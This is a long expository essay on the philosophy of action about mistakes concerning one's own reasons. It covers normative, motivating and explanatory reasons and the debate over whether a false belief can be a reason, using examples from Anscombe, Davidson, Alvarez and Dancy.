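# Mistakes about one's own reasons, and reasons under idealised information

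## What do we ascribe when we say that someone has a reason?

A reason for action is, roughly, a consideration that counts for or against doing something, or one that led somebody to do it. Reasons matter in ethics because people appeal to them to justify what they do, and in the philosophy of action because we ordinarily make sense of a person's behaviour by citing her reasons. Plato and Aristotle discussed the subject, but the present debate took shape in the mid-twentieth century, notably with Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963).

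The sentence "she had a reason to do it" is fairly easy to interpret when the person knows the relevant facts and understands her own motives. When she is mistaken about either, the sentence can be true in one sense and false in another. People mistake petrol for gin, insult someone without realising it, and attribute to kindness what they did out of vanity. Philosophers still disagree about what people's reasons are in such cases and whether better information would give them different ones. Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "reason" for several things.

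### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks to distinguish whether there was a reason for her to introduce the tax from what her reason was. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of introducing it, and may also be her reason for doing so. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and that is no reason for her, as minister, to introduce it.

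A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, though it need not settle whether to do it. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to, so a person deciding whether to tell it has to weigh the two. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which an agent acts. There may still be normative reasons for the corrupt minister's tax, even though she isn't acting on them.

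Shakespeare's Othello shows why two kinds of reason are not enough. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, because even if infidelity could ever favour murder, there was none. The supposed infidelity motivates Othello, since when he deliberates, he thinks about what he believes Desdemona has done and not about his own state of mind. But the fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing, and that is a fact about him. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why an agent acted, whether or not she acted in the light of it.

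Many philosophers have recognised only two kinds of reason, treating "motivating" and "explanatory" as two names for the same kind. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argued against this with everyday examples. Fred gives a lot of money to charity because he is generous. His generosity explains why he gives, but it is not what he sees in favour of giving. Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, but her forgetting did not motivate her to stay away.

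A person's motivating reason may also fail to explain what they do. *Stage Setting*, the opening chapter of the book *Normative Reasons*, describes an employer who chooses candidate A on the ground that A has all the skills the job requires. Candidate B is equally skilled, but the employer has an implicit bias against B. A's skills are the employer's motivating reason. Arguably, the bias explains the choice of A over B, and A's skills do nothing to explain it, because B has them too.

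On Alvarez's view, the classification depends only on the role that a reason plays in a given case, so it does not divide facts into three sorts. A drop in temperature is a reason for her to bring in her tulips, it is her neighbour's reason for bringing in his, and it explains why hers, left outside, died. The same holds for facts about a person's mind. If a man has the delusion that the security services are following him, the fact that he believes this explains why he goes about in disguise and is also an excellent reason for him to see a psychiatrist.

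The term "motivating reason" is somewhat artificial. Othello's jealousy and his desire to kill both motivate him in the everyday sense, but neither is a motivating reason as defined here, because neither is a consideration in the light of which he acts.

### Reasons from the facts and reasons from the agent's point of view

Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley dislikes it. Neither knows there will be dancing at tonight's party. Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, holds that the dancing is still a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley. His test is to imagine a well-meaning bystander who knows all the facts. The bystander would mention the dancing when advising Ronnie but not when advising Bradley.

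Freddie likes dancing as much as Ronnie does, but unlike Ronnie, he has heard that there will be dancing at the party. Freddie's friends can expect him to go, and can fairly criticise him if he stays away for no reason. They can't fairly criticise Ronnie for staying away, because he doesn't know about the dancing. If Ronnie happens to wander into the party, nobody can say that he came for the dancing.

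Ronnie and Freddie share an objective reason, one that the facts give. Only Freddie also has a subjective reason, one that the agent's beliefs or evidence give. Schroeder argues that a subjective reason is not simply an objective reason that the agent knows about, using an example from Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). Bernie (the name is Schroeder's) has asked his hostess for a gin and tonic and is holding a glass of petrol that he takes to be his drink. The well-informed bystander finds nothing in favour of his taking a sip. Yet Bernie resembles Freddie in every respect that set Freddie apart from Ronnie: his friends can expect him to drink, would find it odd if he didn't, and would say afterwards that he drank for a reason. So Bernie has a subjective reason to drink but no objective one.

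Williams himself held that Bernie has no reason to drink the stuff, although he thinks he has one, and that if he drinks it he acts rationally relative to his false belief. In Schroeder's terms, most of this still holds, but there is also a sense in which Bernie does have a reason. In this report, "normative reason" without a qualifier means an objective reason.

A subjective reason need not motivate the person who has it. Freddie has his reason to go whether or not he goes, and if he does go, it may be for the food. It is also not obvious whether objective or subjective reasons are more basic. On the definition Schroeder favours, someone has a subjective reason to do something if there would be an objective reason for her to do it were her beliefs true. Others would define objective reasons in terms of subjective ones, by supposing that the agent believed the truth.

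A case of Judith Thomson's, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why both notions are useful. By a freak coincidence, flipping the light switch when you come home will cause a small lightning flash next door and burn your neighbour badly. You ought to leave the switch alone relative to all the facts, but you may flip it relative to what you know. An adviser who knew the facts would try to give you the first verdict, while the second bears more on whether you deserve blame. Some philosophers go further and hold that a fact affects what you ought to do only if it is within your epistemic reach. The distinction between the two kinds of reason may also be less sharp than it looks. In *Getting Perspective on Objective Reasons*, Schroeder argues that objective reasons are less objective than philosophers have assumed.

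Whether the dancing is a reason for Ronnie or for Bradley depends on what each of them likes. Internalism about reasons is the view that every normative reason is like this in that an agent has it only if it is suitably connected to her motivation. Externalism about reasons is the view that some normative reasons need no such connection. On this view, the wrongness of murder, for example, might be a reason for anyone not to commit it, whatever he wants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) stresses, the dispute is only about normative reasons; it is uncontroversial that motivating reasons involve motivation. Internalism comes in several versions, few of which require the agent to feel any motivation at the moment. Williams, its best-known defender, required only that she could arrive at the motivation by sound deliberation from the motivations she already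 has.

### Four mistakes

With these terms in hand it is possible to separate four ways of going wrong.

- About the facts: Sarah buys a new phone because she thinks someone stole her old one, which is behind the sofa.
- About what one is doing: a dinner guest passes on some news, not knowing that it is a secret, and betrays a confidence.
- About why one is doing it: Jane opens Emma's letter to protect her younger sister, or so she thinks, when she is really satisfying her own curiosity.
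- About what one has reason to do: a driver who knows that he has had four drinks sees no reason to call a taxi.

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks when ignorance makes an act involuntary. He lists the particulars that an agent may not know: who is acting, what he is doing, to whom or what, with what instrument, for what end, and in what manner. No sane person could be ignorant of all of these, and nobody could fail to know that he himself is acting. But a man can say that he did not know that what he revealed was a secret, or that he only meant to show how a catapult worked when it went off. Aristotle's example of ignorance of the end is someone who gives a patient a drink to save him, and the drink kills him. The giver is wrong about what the drink will do but not about his own purpose, so the list contains no clear case of a mistake about one's own motives.

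*A Puzzle About Knowledge in Action* gives the example of Jane, who would say she is protecting her sister when she is in fact prying. The point of the example is that her act is neither impulsive nor accidental. She deliberates, nobody forces her, and others would hold her to account as they would for any act done for reasons. Yet she is wrong about why she acts, and therefore about what she is doing. (How an act can be intentional under one description but not another is a large question of its own.) Williams noted that an unconscious desire may even explain what a man does while giving him no reason to do it, because the act relates to the desire only symbolically.

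The drunk driver has his facts right, and Aristotle did not excuse mistakes of this kind. He held that every wicked person is ignorant of what he ought to do, and that neither this ignorance nor ignorance of a general rule is an excuse. But people also misjudge their reasons innocently. Bernie thinks he has a reason to drink, and Ronnie does not know that he has a reason to go out, in both cases because of a false or missing belief about the facts. Williams added that a person can overlook a reason because she does not know some part of her own motivation. Whether the driver is mistaken about his reasons is contested. If he wants to get home alive, everybody can agree that he has missed a reason. But if he cares about nobody's safety, including his own, and no sound deliberation would bring him to care, an internalist has to say that he has made no mistake about his reasons, even if he is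 at fault in other ways.

Othello makes three of the four mistakes at once. He wrongly believes that Desdemona is unfaithful, that in killing her he is punishing an unfaithful wife, and that he has a reason to kill her. He need not be wrong about why he kills her, because the infidelity he would cite is what moves him.

This report calls a mistake "deep" if correcting it would change what the agent says she is doing or why, and not only how she does it. The term is not standard in the literature. Suppose a woman on her way to see her sick father turns into Mill Lane, unaware of the roadworks there. If she learned about them, she would take another street, but she would still say that she is going to see her father because he is ill, so this mistake is not deep. Suppose that her father in fact recovered last week and has gone to Spain. Her mistake about him is deep, because she could no longer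 give that explanation if she learned the truth.

This definition of a deep mistake has two weaknesses. First, the depth of a mistake depends on which action is in question. The roadworks don't affect "visiting my father", but they do undermine "taking the quickest way". Second, the definition relies on what the agent says, which may change when her reason does not. If Bernie is asked beforehand why he would take a sip, he will answer that it is a gin and tonic. If he is then told about the petrol, he will answer that he would have sipped because he believed it was one. Schroeder thinks that the reason is the same in both answers. Bernie has only dropped wording that would imply there is gin in the glass. So his mistake is deep by the definition, but that alone does not show that his reason was different from the one he first gave.

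### Two uses of "what if she had known?"

People usually only imagine corrections of this kind, because the act is over or the agent never finds out. They then ask, for two different purposes, what she would have done if she had known.

One purpose of imagining that an agent had known the truth is to find the reason she acted on. Suppose somebody had convinced Othello an hour earlier that Desdemona was faithful. If he would then have let her live, that is evidence that her supposed infidelity moved him. If he would have killed her anyway, we begin to look for another motive. The question is about an act that took place, and the imagined knowledge removes one possible motive so that we can judge whether he would still have acted.

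The other purpose is to find the reason a person has, even if there is no act to explain. Ronnie is at home and doesn't know about the dancing. He would go if somebody told him about it, which suggests that he already has a reason to go.

What someone would have done with better information can be evidence both of why they acted and of what they had reason to do, so the two are easy to confuse. Had Bernie known his glass contained petrol, he would have put it down. This supports the claim that he drank because he thought the petrol was gin, and the separate claim that he had a reason not to drink. Someone who confuses these claims may infer that Bernie drank for no reason, since he would have refused had he known. Or, when Ronnie drifts into the party by chance, they may infer that he came for the dancing, since he would have come for it had he known about it.

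Even for the second purpose, "she would have a reason if she knew" does not always amount to "she has a reason". Williams thought that people say "she has a reason" only when the unknown fact bears fairly closely and immediately on what the agent does, and otherwise say that she would have one if she knew. He did not try to say where the boundary lies, but he suggested that it must have to do with when the agent's ignorance helps explain what she actually does, as Bernie's ignorance of the petrol helps explain why he drinks it.

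## What was the agent's reason when the belief she acted on was false?

A woman gives her cousin money because he tells her that he can't pay his rent. He is lying, and he spends the money on a television. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, uses roughly this example to ask what the woman's reason was. It can't have been the fact that her cousin needed the money, because there was no such fact. Yet she didn't act on a whim, and she could have said why she was helping him.

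This is an error case, one in which the consideration an agent acts on is false. Philosophers have given three main accounts of such cases. According to psychologism, a motivating reason is a mental state, so the woman's reason was her believing that her cousin needed the money, perhaps together with her wish to help him. According to factualism, all reasons are facts, so she had only an apparent reason, something she mistook for a reason. According to propositionalism, a motivating reason is what the agent believes, true or false, so her reason was that her cousin needed the money, although he didn't.

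Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, counts Jonathan Dancy as a factualist and Alvarez as a propositionalist, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reverses these labels. The encyclopedia's labels suit cases of false belief better, since Dancy accepts that a falsehood can be someone's reason and Alvarez denies it. But "propositionalism" fits Dancy only loosely, because he thinks reasons are ways the world is, not propositions that represent it.

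### Is the reason a state of mind?

Davidson's 1963 article is the usual source for psychologism. He held that an action is intentional when a "pro-attitude" (roughly, a desire for some end) and a belief about how to achieve that end cause it in the right way. He called this pair of mental states the agent's "primary reason". Michael Smith defended a similar view in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Error cases need no special treatment under psychologism, because the woman had her belief and her wish to help whether or not her cousin was honest. Psychologism also seems to explain why a consideration can't motivate someone who is unaware of it.

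In 2008 Alvarez described psychologism as the dominant view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls it a minority one. The main argument against it starts from what people think about when they decide what to do. The woman thought about her cousin's finances, not about her own mind. When she hears about the television, she discovers that what moved her to give him the money was false. It is still true that she believed him, but false that he needed the money, so Alvarez concludes that the latter is what moved her.

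The phrase "her reason was her belief" is ambiguous, because "her belief" can mean either her believing something or what she believes. The cousin's need could not have moved her unless she believed in it, but it doesn't follow that her reason was her believing it. Alvarez compares this to shopping, where I can't pay with money unless I have it, but I pay with the money, not with my having it.

Defenders of psychologism can also appeal to how people talk. Once we know about the lie, we stop saying "she gave it to him because he needed it" and say "because she believed he needed it". Alvarez explains this change differently. "She left because the concert had finished" implies that it had finished. Someone who thinks it hadn't, or isn't sure, can say "because she believed it had" to describe what moved her without endorsing it. The belief is then an explanatory reason, but this doesn't show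 whether it was also her motivating reason.

Freitag agrees with proponents of the argument from deliberation that people who give their reasons are usually thinking about the world, but he has recently argued that this supports psychologism. Suppose that Mary says she is going to London because John is there. On the usual reading, she is asserting a connection between John's whereabouts and her trip. Freitag compares this with a case in which, after a lecture on neurophysiology, she says she is going because certain neurons have fired. If she learns that they haven't, she looks for another explanation and still intends to go. But if she learns that John isn't in London, she gives up the trip. If she learns only that John has a double, so that the friend who saw him may have been wrong, she becomes less keen to go. Freitag infers that when Mary gives her reason, she is expressing a belief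 and showing that her intention rests on it, rather than offering a theory about her intention. He concludes that her reason is the belief.

The comparison shows that giving a reason is different from explaining one's own behaviour as an observer might, but Freitag's last step, to psychologism, is less convincing. Dancy and Alvarez accept that John's being in London can't motivate Mary unless she believes it, so they can agree that her intention depends on her belief. To reach psychologism, Freitag must also assume that the reason Mary gives is whatever she connects to her intention with "because". He calls this assumption natural, but his opponents don't have to accept it.

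### The normative constraint

Dancy (2000), in *Practical Reality*, argued that the orthodox view makes it impossible to understand how anyone can act for a good reason. Suppose the cousin had been honest. The fact that he can't pay his rent then favours giving him money. The woman's belief that he can't pay doesn't favour the gift in the same way, since she could believe it even if he were well off. But if her motivating reason was a mental state, she wasn't moved by what favoured her action, and the same would be true of nearly everyone who acts well. Dancy's "normative constraint" rules this out by requiring a motivating reason to be the sort of thing that could be a reason for the action.

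One response is that the woman's reason was the fact that she believed her cousin, not the mental state itself. Facts can favour actions, so this version of psychologism formally satisfies the constraint. But people rarely act on facts about their own beliefs. The man with the delusion about the security services may be an exception when he goes to a psychiatrist.

Susanne Mantel has argued that the constraint doesn't require motivating and normative reasons to be identical, and that it might be enough for them to correspond. If the cousin is honest, the content of the woman's belief matches the fact that favours giving him money, so perhaps she can act for a good reason even though her motivating reason is a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply ambiguous. If it means that the content of the belief is the reason, it gives up psychologism, because what somebody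 believes isn't a mental state. If it means that a mental state with the right content can be a good reason, it's unclear how the reply addresses Dancy's objection.

This second criticism may be too hasty. Everybody in this debate can accept that people sometimes act for good reasons. Dancy thinks this requires that the same thing both favours the action and moves the agent, which Mantel disputes. The idea that the facts which justify us can also move us is appealing, and giving it up is a real disadvantage of psychologism, but someone who gives it up doesn't contradict herself.

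### Can a false consideration be a reason?

If the woman's reason wasn't her state of mind, we still have to ask whether it could have been something false. Drake (2017), in *The (Ir)relevance of Truth to Rationality*, argues that it could, using an example he first heard in a seminar of Dancy's. Edmund is skating on a pond and keeps to the edge. When you ask why, he says the ice in the middle is thin. Later you skate out to the middle and find that it isn't. Drake points out that this doesn't make you wonder what Edmund's reason really was, because he told you his reason and you were right to believe him.

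Peter Unger thought it inconsistent to say that something was a person's reason and then deny that it was true. His example was "His reason was that the store was going to close, but it wasn't." "He believed that the store was going to close, but it wasn't" is fine. Alvarez compares sentences like Unger's with G. E. Moore's paradox about belief. "I believe that he is ill, but he isn't" is odd, but a similar sentence about someone else's belief, or about what I used to believe, is not. "She's giving him the money because he needs it, although he doesn't" is odd even though it is about someone else, and it remains odd in the past tense. Alvarez's explanation is that "because" and "her reason was that" are factive, which means that they imply the truth of what follows them, as "she knew that" does.

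Another argument for factualism relies less on how sentences sound. When someone acts for a reason, that reason can explain what she does. But only something that is the case can explain anything. If there was no flying baseball, a flying baseball can't explain the broken window. So it seems that a reason for which someone acts must be something that is the case.

*Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality* (Alvarez 2018) discusses two answers Dancy has given to this question. In 2000 he denied that explanations of action have to cite truths. On that view, Edmund's reason, that the ice is thin, explains why he keeps to the edge even if the ice is thick. Most philosophers found this unacceptable, and by 2014 Dancy had abandoned it. He now says that the explanation of an action is that the agent did it for a certain reason, which can be true even when the reason itself is false.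 So Edmund's behaviour is explained by his keeping to the edge for the reason that the ice was thin, not by the ice being thin. Drake similarly distinguishes between being an explanation and contributing to one.

Dancy's later answer deals with the argument about explanation, because it explains the action by citing a truth, but it does less to remove the oddity that Unger noticed. Alvarez finds "Othello kills Desdemona for the reason that she has been unfaithful, although she hasn't" only marginally better than the same sentence with "because of the fact that". She grants that we can make sense of it as a report of what Othello would have said, with a correction added. But Drake finds nothing suspicious in saying that his wife went to a shop for the reason that it had the ice cream she likes, when it didn't. Since competent speakers disagree about such sentences, judgments about them don't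 settle much.

Alvarez herself thinks that the woman with the dishonest cousin acted for an apparent reason, because the woman treated a falsehood as a fact that favoured giving him money. The fact that she believed it explains what she did, but the belief didn't give her a motivating reason. Someone might object that she had a bad reason, which is still a reason, just as a blunt knife is still a knife. Alvarez replies with the case of Martin Lang, who paid £100,000 for a supposed Chagall in 2005 and learned in 2014 that it was a forgery. Lang had no Chagall at all, rather than a bad one. Alvarez thinks evidence works in the same way. If a witness saw the suspect near the scene of a crime, the police have weak evidence against him, but if the witness really saw somebody else, the sighting gives them none.

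Jennifer Hornsby thinks that someone who acts on a false belief has a reason for acting. Suppose Sam is walking to a café on Beech Street because he believes that Ann is there, and she isn't. Hornsby says that there is no reason for Sam to go to the café, but that he still has one, and that an onlooker who knows only what Sam believes can tell us what it is. Alvarez replies that the onlooker knows what moved Sam, but not necessarily whether it was a reason. Hornsby adds that a structural flaw may be the reason why a bridge collapsed, although the bridge had no reason to collapse, so Sam's false belief can't just be a "reason why" of that kind. Alvarez accepts this contrast, and explains that we can make sense of Sam's walk from his own point of view because he has an apparent reason, while a bridge has neither real nor apparent reasons.

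She also objects that Dancy's view conflicts with his own criticism of philosophers who treat motivating and normative reasons as two different sorts of thing. A falsehood can never be a normative reason, so if some motivating reasons are falsehoods, they seem to be of a different sort. Dancy can reply that the normative constraint requires only that a motivating reason be capable of favouring the action, and the cousin's need would have favoured the gift if it had been real.

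Factualists also have to explain how the deceived woman can have acted rationally. Juan Comesaña and Matthew McGrath press this point with two drinkers, one with gin in his glass and the other with petrol. We can similarly compare the deceived woman with a second woman, whose cousin tells the same story truthfully. The two women seem equally rational. If acting rationally means acting for reasons that make the action reasonable, then the deceived woman must have had such reasons. A factualist can point to facts available to both women, such as what their cousins told them. Comesaña and McGrath respond that the second woman would then have an additional reason, her cousin's actual need, and would implausibly be more rational.

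Alvarez doubts that this follows, but her main reply is to reject the principle about rationality. She suggests that someone acts rationally if she acts on reasonably formed beliefs that would, if true, favour what she does. Both women meet this standard. The reply seems adequate, though it means that a person can act rationally without acting for any real reason.

### Acting on a fact without knowing it

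Suppose that the second woman's cousin does need the money for his rent, but she believes it only on a hunch. Is his need then her reason? Unger, Hornsby and John Hyman think that to act in the light of a fact, one must know it and not merely believe it. Hyman's example is a gambler who bets heavily on a horse called Pegasus because he has a hunch that it will win the Grand National. Even if Pegasus does win, the gambler was lucky, and was not guided by the fact that it was going to win.

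Even a justified true belief may not be enough for a fact to guide someone's action. Someone glances at a clock that reads five and leaves for an appointment. The clock has stopped, but it happens to be five. Her belief is true and justified, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the knowledge requirement would say that she too was lucky and that the time didn't guide her.

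If the knowledge requirement is correct, people who act on true beliefs that fall short of knowledge also act on merely apparent reasons. In her 2008 paper, Alvarez took no position on the requirement, but she accepted that if Hyman was right, she would have to say that a motivating reason is something the agent knows. An agent can also fail the requirement without making a deep mistake. If the person in the example learned that the clock had stopped, but also that it really was five, she could still say that she left because it was five. Her mistake about the clock isn't deep, but on Hyman's view she wasn't guided by the time.

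Dustin Locke argues against the requirement with a well-known example from the theory of knowledge. A man is driving through countryside full of façades that look just like barns from the road. By chance, he is looking at the only real barn nearby. Most philosophers say he doesn't know it's a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. Locke thinks the man may still drive towards it guided by the fact that it is a barn.

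This seems right, and the clock case suggests why. The time of day did not produce the reading on the stopped clock, whereas the driver believes that there is a barn in front of him because he can see one. Perhaps being guided by a fact requires a suitable connection between the fact and one's belief, and this connection can hold even when one's surroundings are too deceptive for knowledge. But Locke's example works only if the driver doesn't know that it's a barn. Someone who thinks he does know can still hold that being guided by a fact requires knowing it.

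### Is the dispute merely verbal?

Cunningham (2021), in *The matter of motivating reasons*, takes seriously the suspicion that these philosophers agree about everything that happened and are only arguing about the word "reason". He uses a test devised by David Chalmers, which is to ban the disputed term and see whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. A man runs through an airport because he has misread his watch and thinks he has fifteen minutes to catch his flight, when he has an hour. Without the word "reason", there seems to be nothing left to argue about, because all sides can agree that he is running because he believes he is short of time, that he takes the shortage of time to favour running, and that he isn't in fact short of time.

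In the dispute over psychologism, too, everyone can distinguish the mental states that cause an action from what the agent takes to favour it, and they disagree only about which of the two to call a "motivating reason". Many philosophers now define a motivating reason as the consideration in the light of which someone acts, and this definition already favours the opponents of psychologism.

Cunningham nevertheless thinks that a real disagreement lies behind these arguments. Philosophers often defend psychologism or propositionalism by starting with an error case. They say that the man in the airport is acting rationally and that anyone who acts rationally acts for a reason, so he must have one. Then they extend whatever they say about him to people whose beliefs are true. But one could deny that acting rationally requires acting for a reason, and say instead that the man's mind is working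 as it should. Cunningham argues that to resist this suggestion, defenders of both views need a substantive theory of rationality, on which acting rationally means responding to a special kind of "ought" that depends on how things seem to the agent, not on how they are. For defenders of psychologism, this would be a requirement to keep one's attitudes coherent, and for propositionalists, a requirement to do what would be right if one's beliefs were true.

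He thinks that both theories misdescribe what it is like to act rationally. If Cassidy goes to dinner with an acquaintance because she promised to, she has the promise in mind. She isn't thinking that it would be incoherent to stay at home, or that she has a second, subjective obligation beyond the ordinary one. There is also something wrong with a person who visits a sick relative partly because, given his beliefs, it would be incoherent not to go.

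This objection assumes that a rational agent must be aware of whatever makes her action rational, which some philosophers would deny. It also affects only those who argue from the rationality of deceived agents. Drake's initial argument about Edmund relies on what we would ordinarily say about his reason, and doesn't mention rationality. But on Cunningham's account, a propositionalist who relies only on what we would say may be defending only a claim about English. Alvarez denies that her side of the dispute is purely terminological. She thinks the issue is whether "reason" expresses a single notion when we ask what favours an action, what explains it and what motivated it. Those who think that reasons are essentially premises in reasoning will find it easier to accept false reasons than those who think that reasons must be able to justify or explain.

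The choice does affect whether a deceived person and an informed one act for the same reason. Defenders of psychologism can say that the two women with the cousins do, because they share a belief and a wish to help. Propositionalists can agree, because the same consideration moves both women. On Schroeder's view, for example, the man with the petrol has the same subjective reason to drink as somebody with gin. Factualists must say that the women's reasons differ, since the honest cousin's need is a fact and the liar's isn't. But Alvarez can add that both women act on the same belief, which is a real reason in one case and only an apparent one in the other.

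The three accounts also differ on what the deceived woman learns when she hears about the television. A factualist would say that she never had the reason she thought she had. A propositionalist would say that she had it, but that it was false. A defender of psychologism would say that her reason was a mistaken belief. But none of them would conclude from this that she had some other motive, such as wanting her cousin's gratitude.

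## Can a false belief make an agent's description of her own action wrong?

The woman whose cousin lied to her might have said, as she handed him the money, "I'm helping him pay his rent." In fact she was helping him buy a television. Her false belief made her wrong about what she was doing, as well as about what favoured doing it. She still knew that she was giving her cousin money, and she was doing that intentionally.

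### One action, many descriptions

Anscombe, in *Intention*, explained how an agent can be both right and wrong about a single action. The action has many descriptions, and the agent may know of it under some but not others. A man who knows that he is sawing a plank may not know that it is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm up and down, filling the tank and poisoning the people who live there. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is filling the tank intentionally but not poisoning anybody intentionally. He can give a reason for filling the tank, but if asked why he is poisoning the household, he will reject the question because he didn't know that he was.

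Davidson took up the idea in "Agency" (1971), which he reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Hamlet stabs a man hiding behind the arras, a curtain in his mother's room, and the man turns out to be Polonius, the king's adviser. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras, but he doesn't intentionally kill Polonius. Yet there is only one killing, because Polonius is the man behind the arras. If we sorted actions into intentional and unintentional ones, this killing would belong in both groups. Davidson therefore concludes that an action is intentional only under a description.

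His other example is a man who spills his coffee. He may do it on purpose, he may do it because he thinks it is tea and means to spill the tea, or he may do it because somebody jogs his hand. When somebody jogs his hand, the spilling isn't his action. When he mistakes the coffee for tea, he doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but the spilling is still his action because he intentionally spills what is in his cup, and that is the same event. Davidson generalises this into a test on which a person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under some description. The test also covers mistakes such as misreading a sign. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose, but misreading is an action because anyone who does it is intentionally reading the sign.

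Not everyone agrees that there is only one action in such cases. Arthur Danto held that someone who moves a stone with his hand performs two actions, and that moving the hand causes the moving of the stone. Davidson replies with a queen who moves her hand so that poison runs into the king's ear. If killing him were a further action, she would have something left to do after moving her hand, but all that remains is for the poison to work. This reply implies that the queen has killed the king once she has moved her hand, which is odd if he dies hours later. (Davidson later changed his mind about how to deal with the timing.) The dispute matters less for the study of mistakes, because someone who counts two actions can say that Hamlet was right about one and wrong about the other.

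A reason also explains an action under a particular description. On Davidson's account, a person's reason for an action includes a belief that the action, described in a certain way, has some feature she wants. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to light up a room and believes that turning on the light will do so. This desire and belief explain why she turns on the light, but to explain why she flips the switch, we have to add her belief that flipping it will light up the room. So we can't tell whether "she did it for this reason" is true until we know how to describe what she did.

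### How much does the agent have to take back?

An agent who learns that she was mistaken may only have to add to her account of what she is doing and why, or she may have to withdraw part of it. The more she has to withdraw, the deeper her mistake.

If someone tells the man at the pump about the poison, he will presumably stop, but he doesn't have to take back his account of what he was doing. He was filling the tank, and if he was doing it because the owners were paying him, that is still why he did it. He only has to add that he was also poisoning them. So a mistake about a side effect can be shallow even when it is terrible and the agent would never have acted if he had known. Similarly, a dinner guest who unknowingly betrays a confidence is still right that he was passing on some news.

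A mistake about who or what one is dealing with can make a description of one's action wrong, not just incomplete. Oedipus strikes a stranger on the road, not knowing that the man is his father. Since he hadn't taken him for anybody else, he too only has to add to his description when he learns the truth. Hamlet kills Polonius, taking him for King Claudius, the uncle who murdered his father. According to Bevington, Hamlet has every good reason to think so. When he lifts the curtain, he has to withdraw "I'm killing the king", but "I'm killing the man behind the arras" is still correct.

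It is still true that Hamlet stabbed the man behind the arras because he took him for Claudius. Philosophers who allow false reasons can add that his reason was that the man was Claudius, while Alvarez would call this an apparent reason. But "Hamlet killed Polonius to avenge his father" is at best misleading, because it attaches the reason to a description under which Hamlet never thought the act would avenge anybody.

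The play is less clear-cut than the philosophers' example. When his mother asks what he has done, Hamlet answers that he doesn't know, and asks whether it is the king. He seems to have stabbed on a guess that it was. If so, he was never sure that "I'm killing the king" was true, though he meant to kill him.

Whether a mistake about an object affects the agent's reason depends on what the reason was. Davidson doesn't say why his man wants to empty his cup. Whatever the reason, the man must withdraw "I'm spilling the tea" once he learns that the cup held coffee. If he wanted to ruin the tablecloth, he can go on giving that reason, since coffee works as well as tea. If he was emptying the cup because he thought somebody had drugged the tea, he must withdraw his reason too.

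Hamlet was right that he was killing someone, but people can also be wrong about the kind of thing they are doing. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button that he thinks will summon a steward with a cup of tea. The button instead fires a torpedo, which sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer has to withdraw "I'm ordering tea" but can keep "I'm pressing this button". We can still say that he pressed it to get tea, since people often act for the sake of things they don't get. But we can't say that he pressed it because it rings for the steward, only that he pressed it because he believed it did. And nobody would say that he sank the *Bismarck* to get a cup of tea, even though, on Davidson's view, sinking the ship and pressing the button were the same action.

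The most extreme case is a patient William James describes in *The Principles of Psychology*, who believes that he has moved his arm when somebody has been holding it still. "I moved my arm" is false, and there is no arm movement to describe in some other way, but "I tried to move my arm" is still true.

Philosophers disagree about whether the patient has done anything. Davidson says that trying to do one thing may simply be doing another, as when I try to turn on the light by flicking the switch. The patient didn't do anything else, unless he tensed his muscles. Others think that trying is itself an action, even when nothing comes of it. On either view, we can't say that he moved his arm for a reason, since he didn't move it, but we can say why he tried. His reason for trying may even have been a good one, for example if someone really had asked him to move his arm. So an agent can be completely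 mistaken about what he is doing even though the consideration that moved him was true. The officer with the torpedo, by contrast, did act, but on a false belief about the button.

### The shopping list

These cases seem to conflict with another of Anscombe's claims, that a person acting intentionally knows without observation what she is doing. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, gives the example of Ellie, who is climbing a tree to save a cat. Onlookers find out what she is doing by watching her, but Ellie doesn't find out by watching herself or by feeling her limbs move. Lam points out that we can notice that we are tapping a foot to the music, or that our legs are crossed, but that we don't speak of noticing what we are doing intentionally.

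Perception still matters to an agent's knowledge of her action. Hamlet couldn't have known that someone was behind the arras if he hadn't heard him. Some philosophers have concluded from such facts that an agent knows only her intention, or perhaps her bodily movement, without observation, and learns the rest by looking. Anscombe called this a mad account. She thought that an agent knows what is actually happening without observation, and that onlookers know the same thing in a different way. On a plausible reading, Hamlet learns about the room through his senses, but he doesn't discover by watching himself that he is stabbing someone in it.

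Anscombe explained the difference between these two ways of knowing with a shopping list. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what the man puts in his basket. At the end the two lists ought to be the same. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he amends the list. His mistake is one of judgement. But if the shopper has butter on his list and has bought margarine, he has made a mistake in performance, and he has to go back to the shelves instead of changing the list.

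Philosophers often express this contrast by saying that beliefs and intentions have opposite "directions of fit", because a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match an intention. Frost (2012) argues that this idea is hopeless because it makes practical thinking look like a mirror image of theoretical thinking. The shopping example shows one way in which they are not mirror images. If there is no butter, the shopper may sensibly cross it off his list, but the detective may never correct an error in his list by changing what is in the basket.

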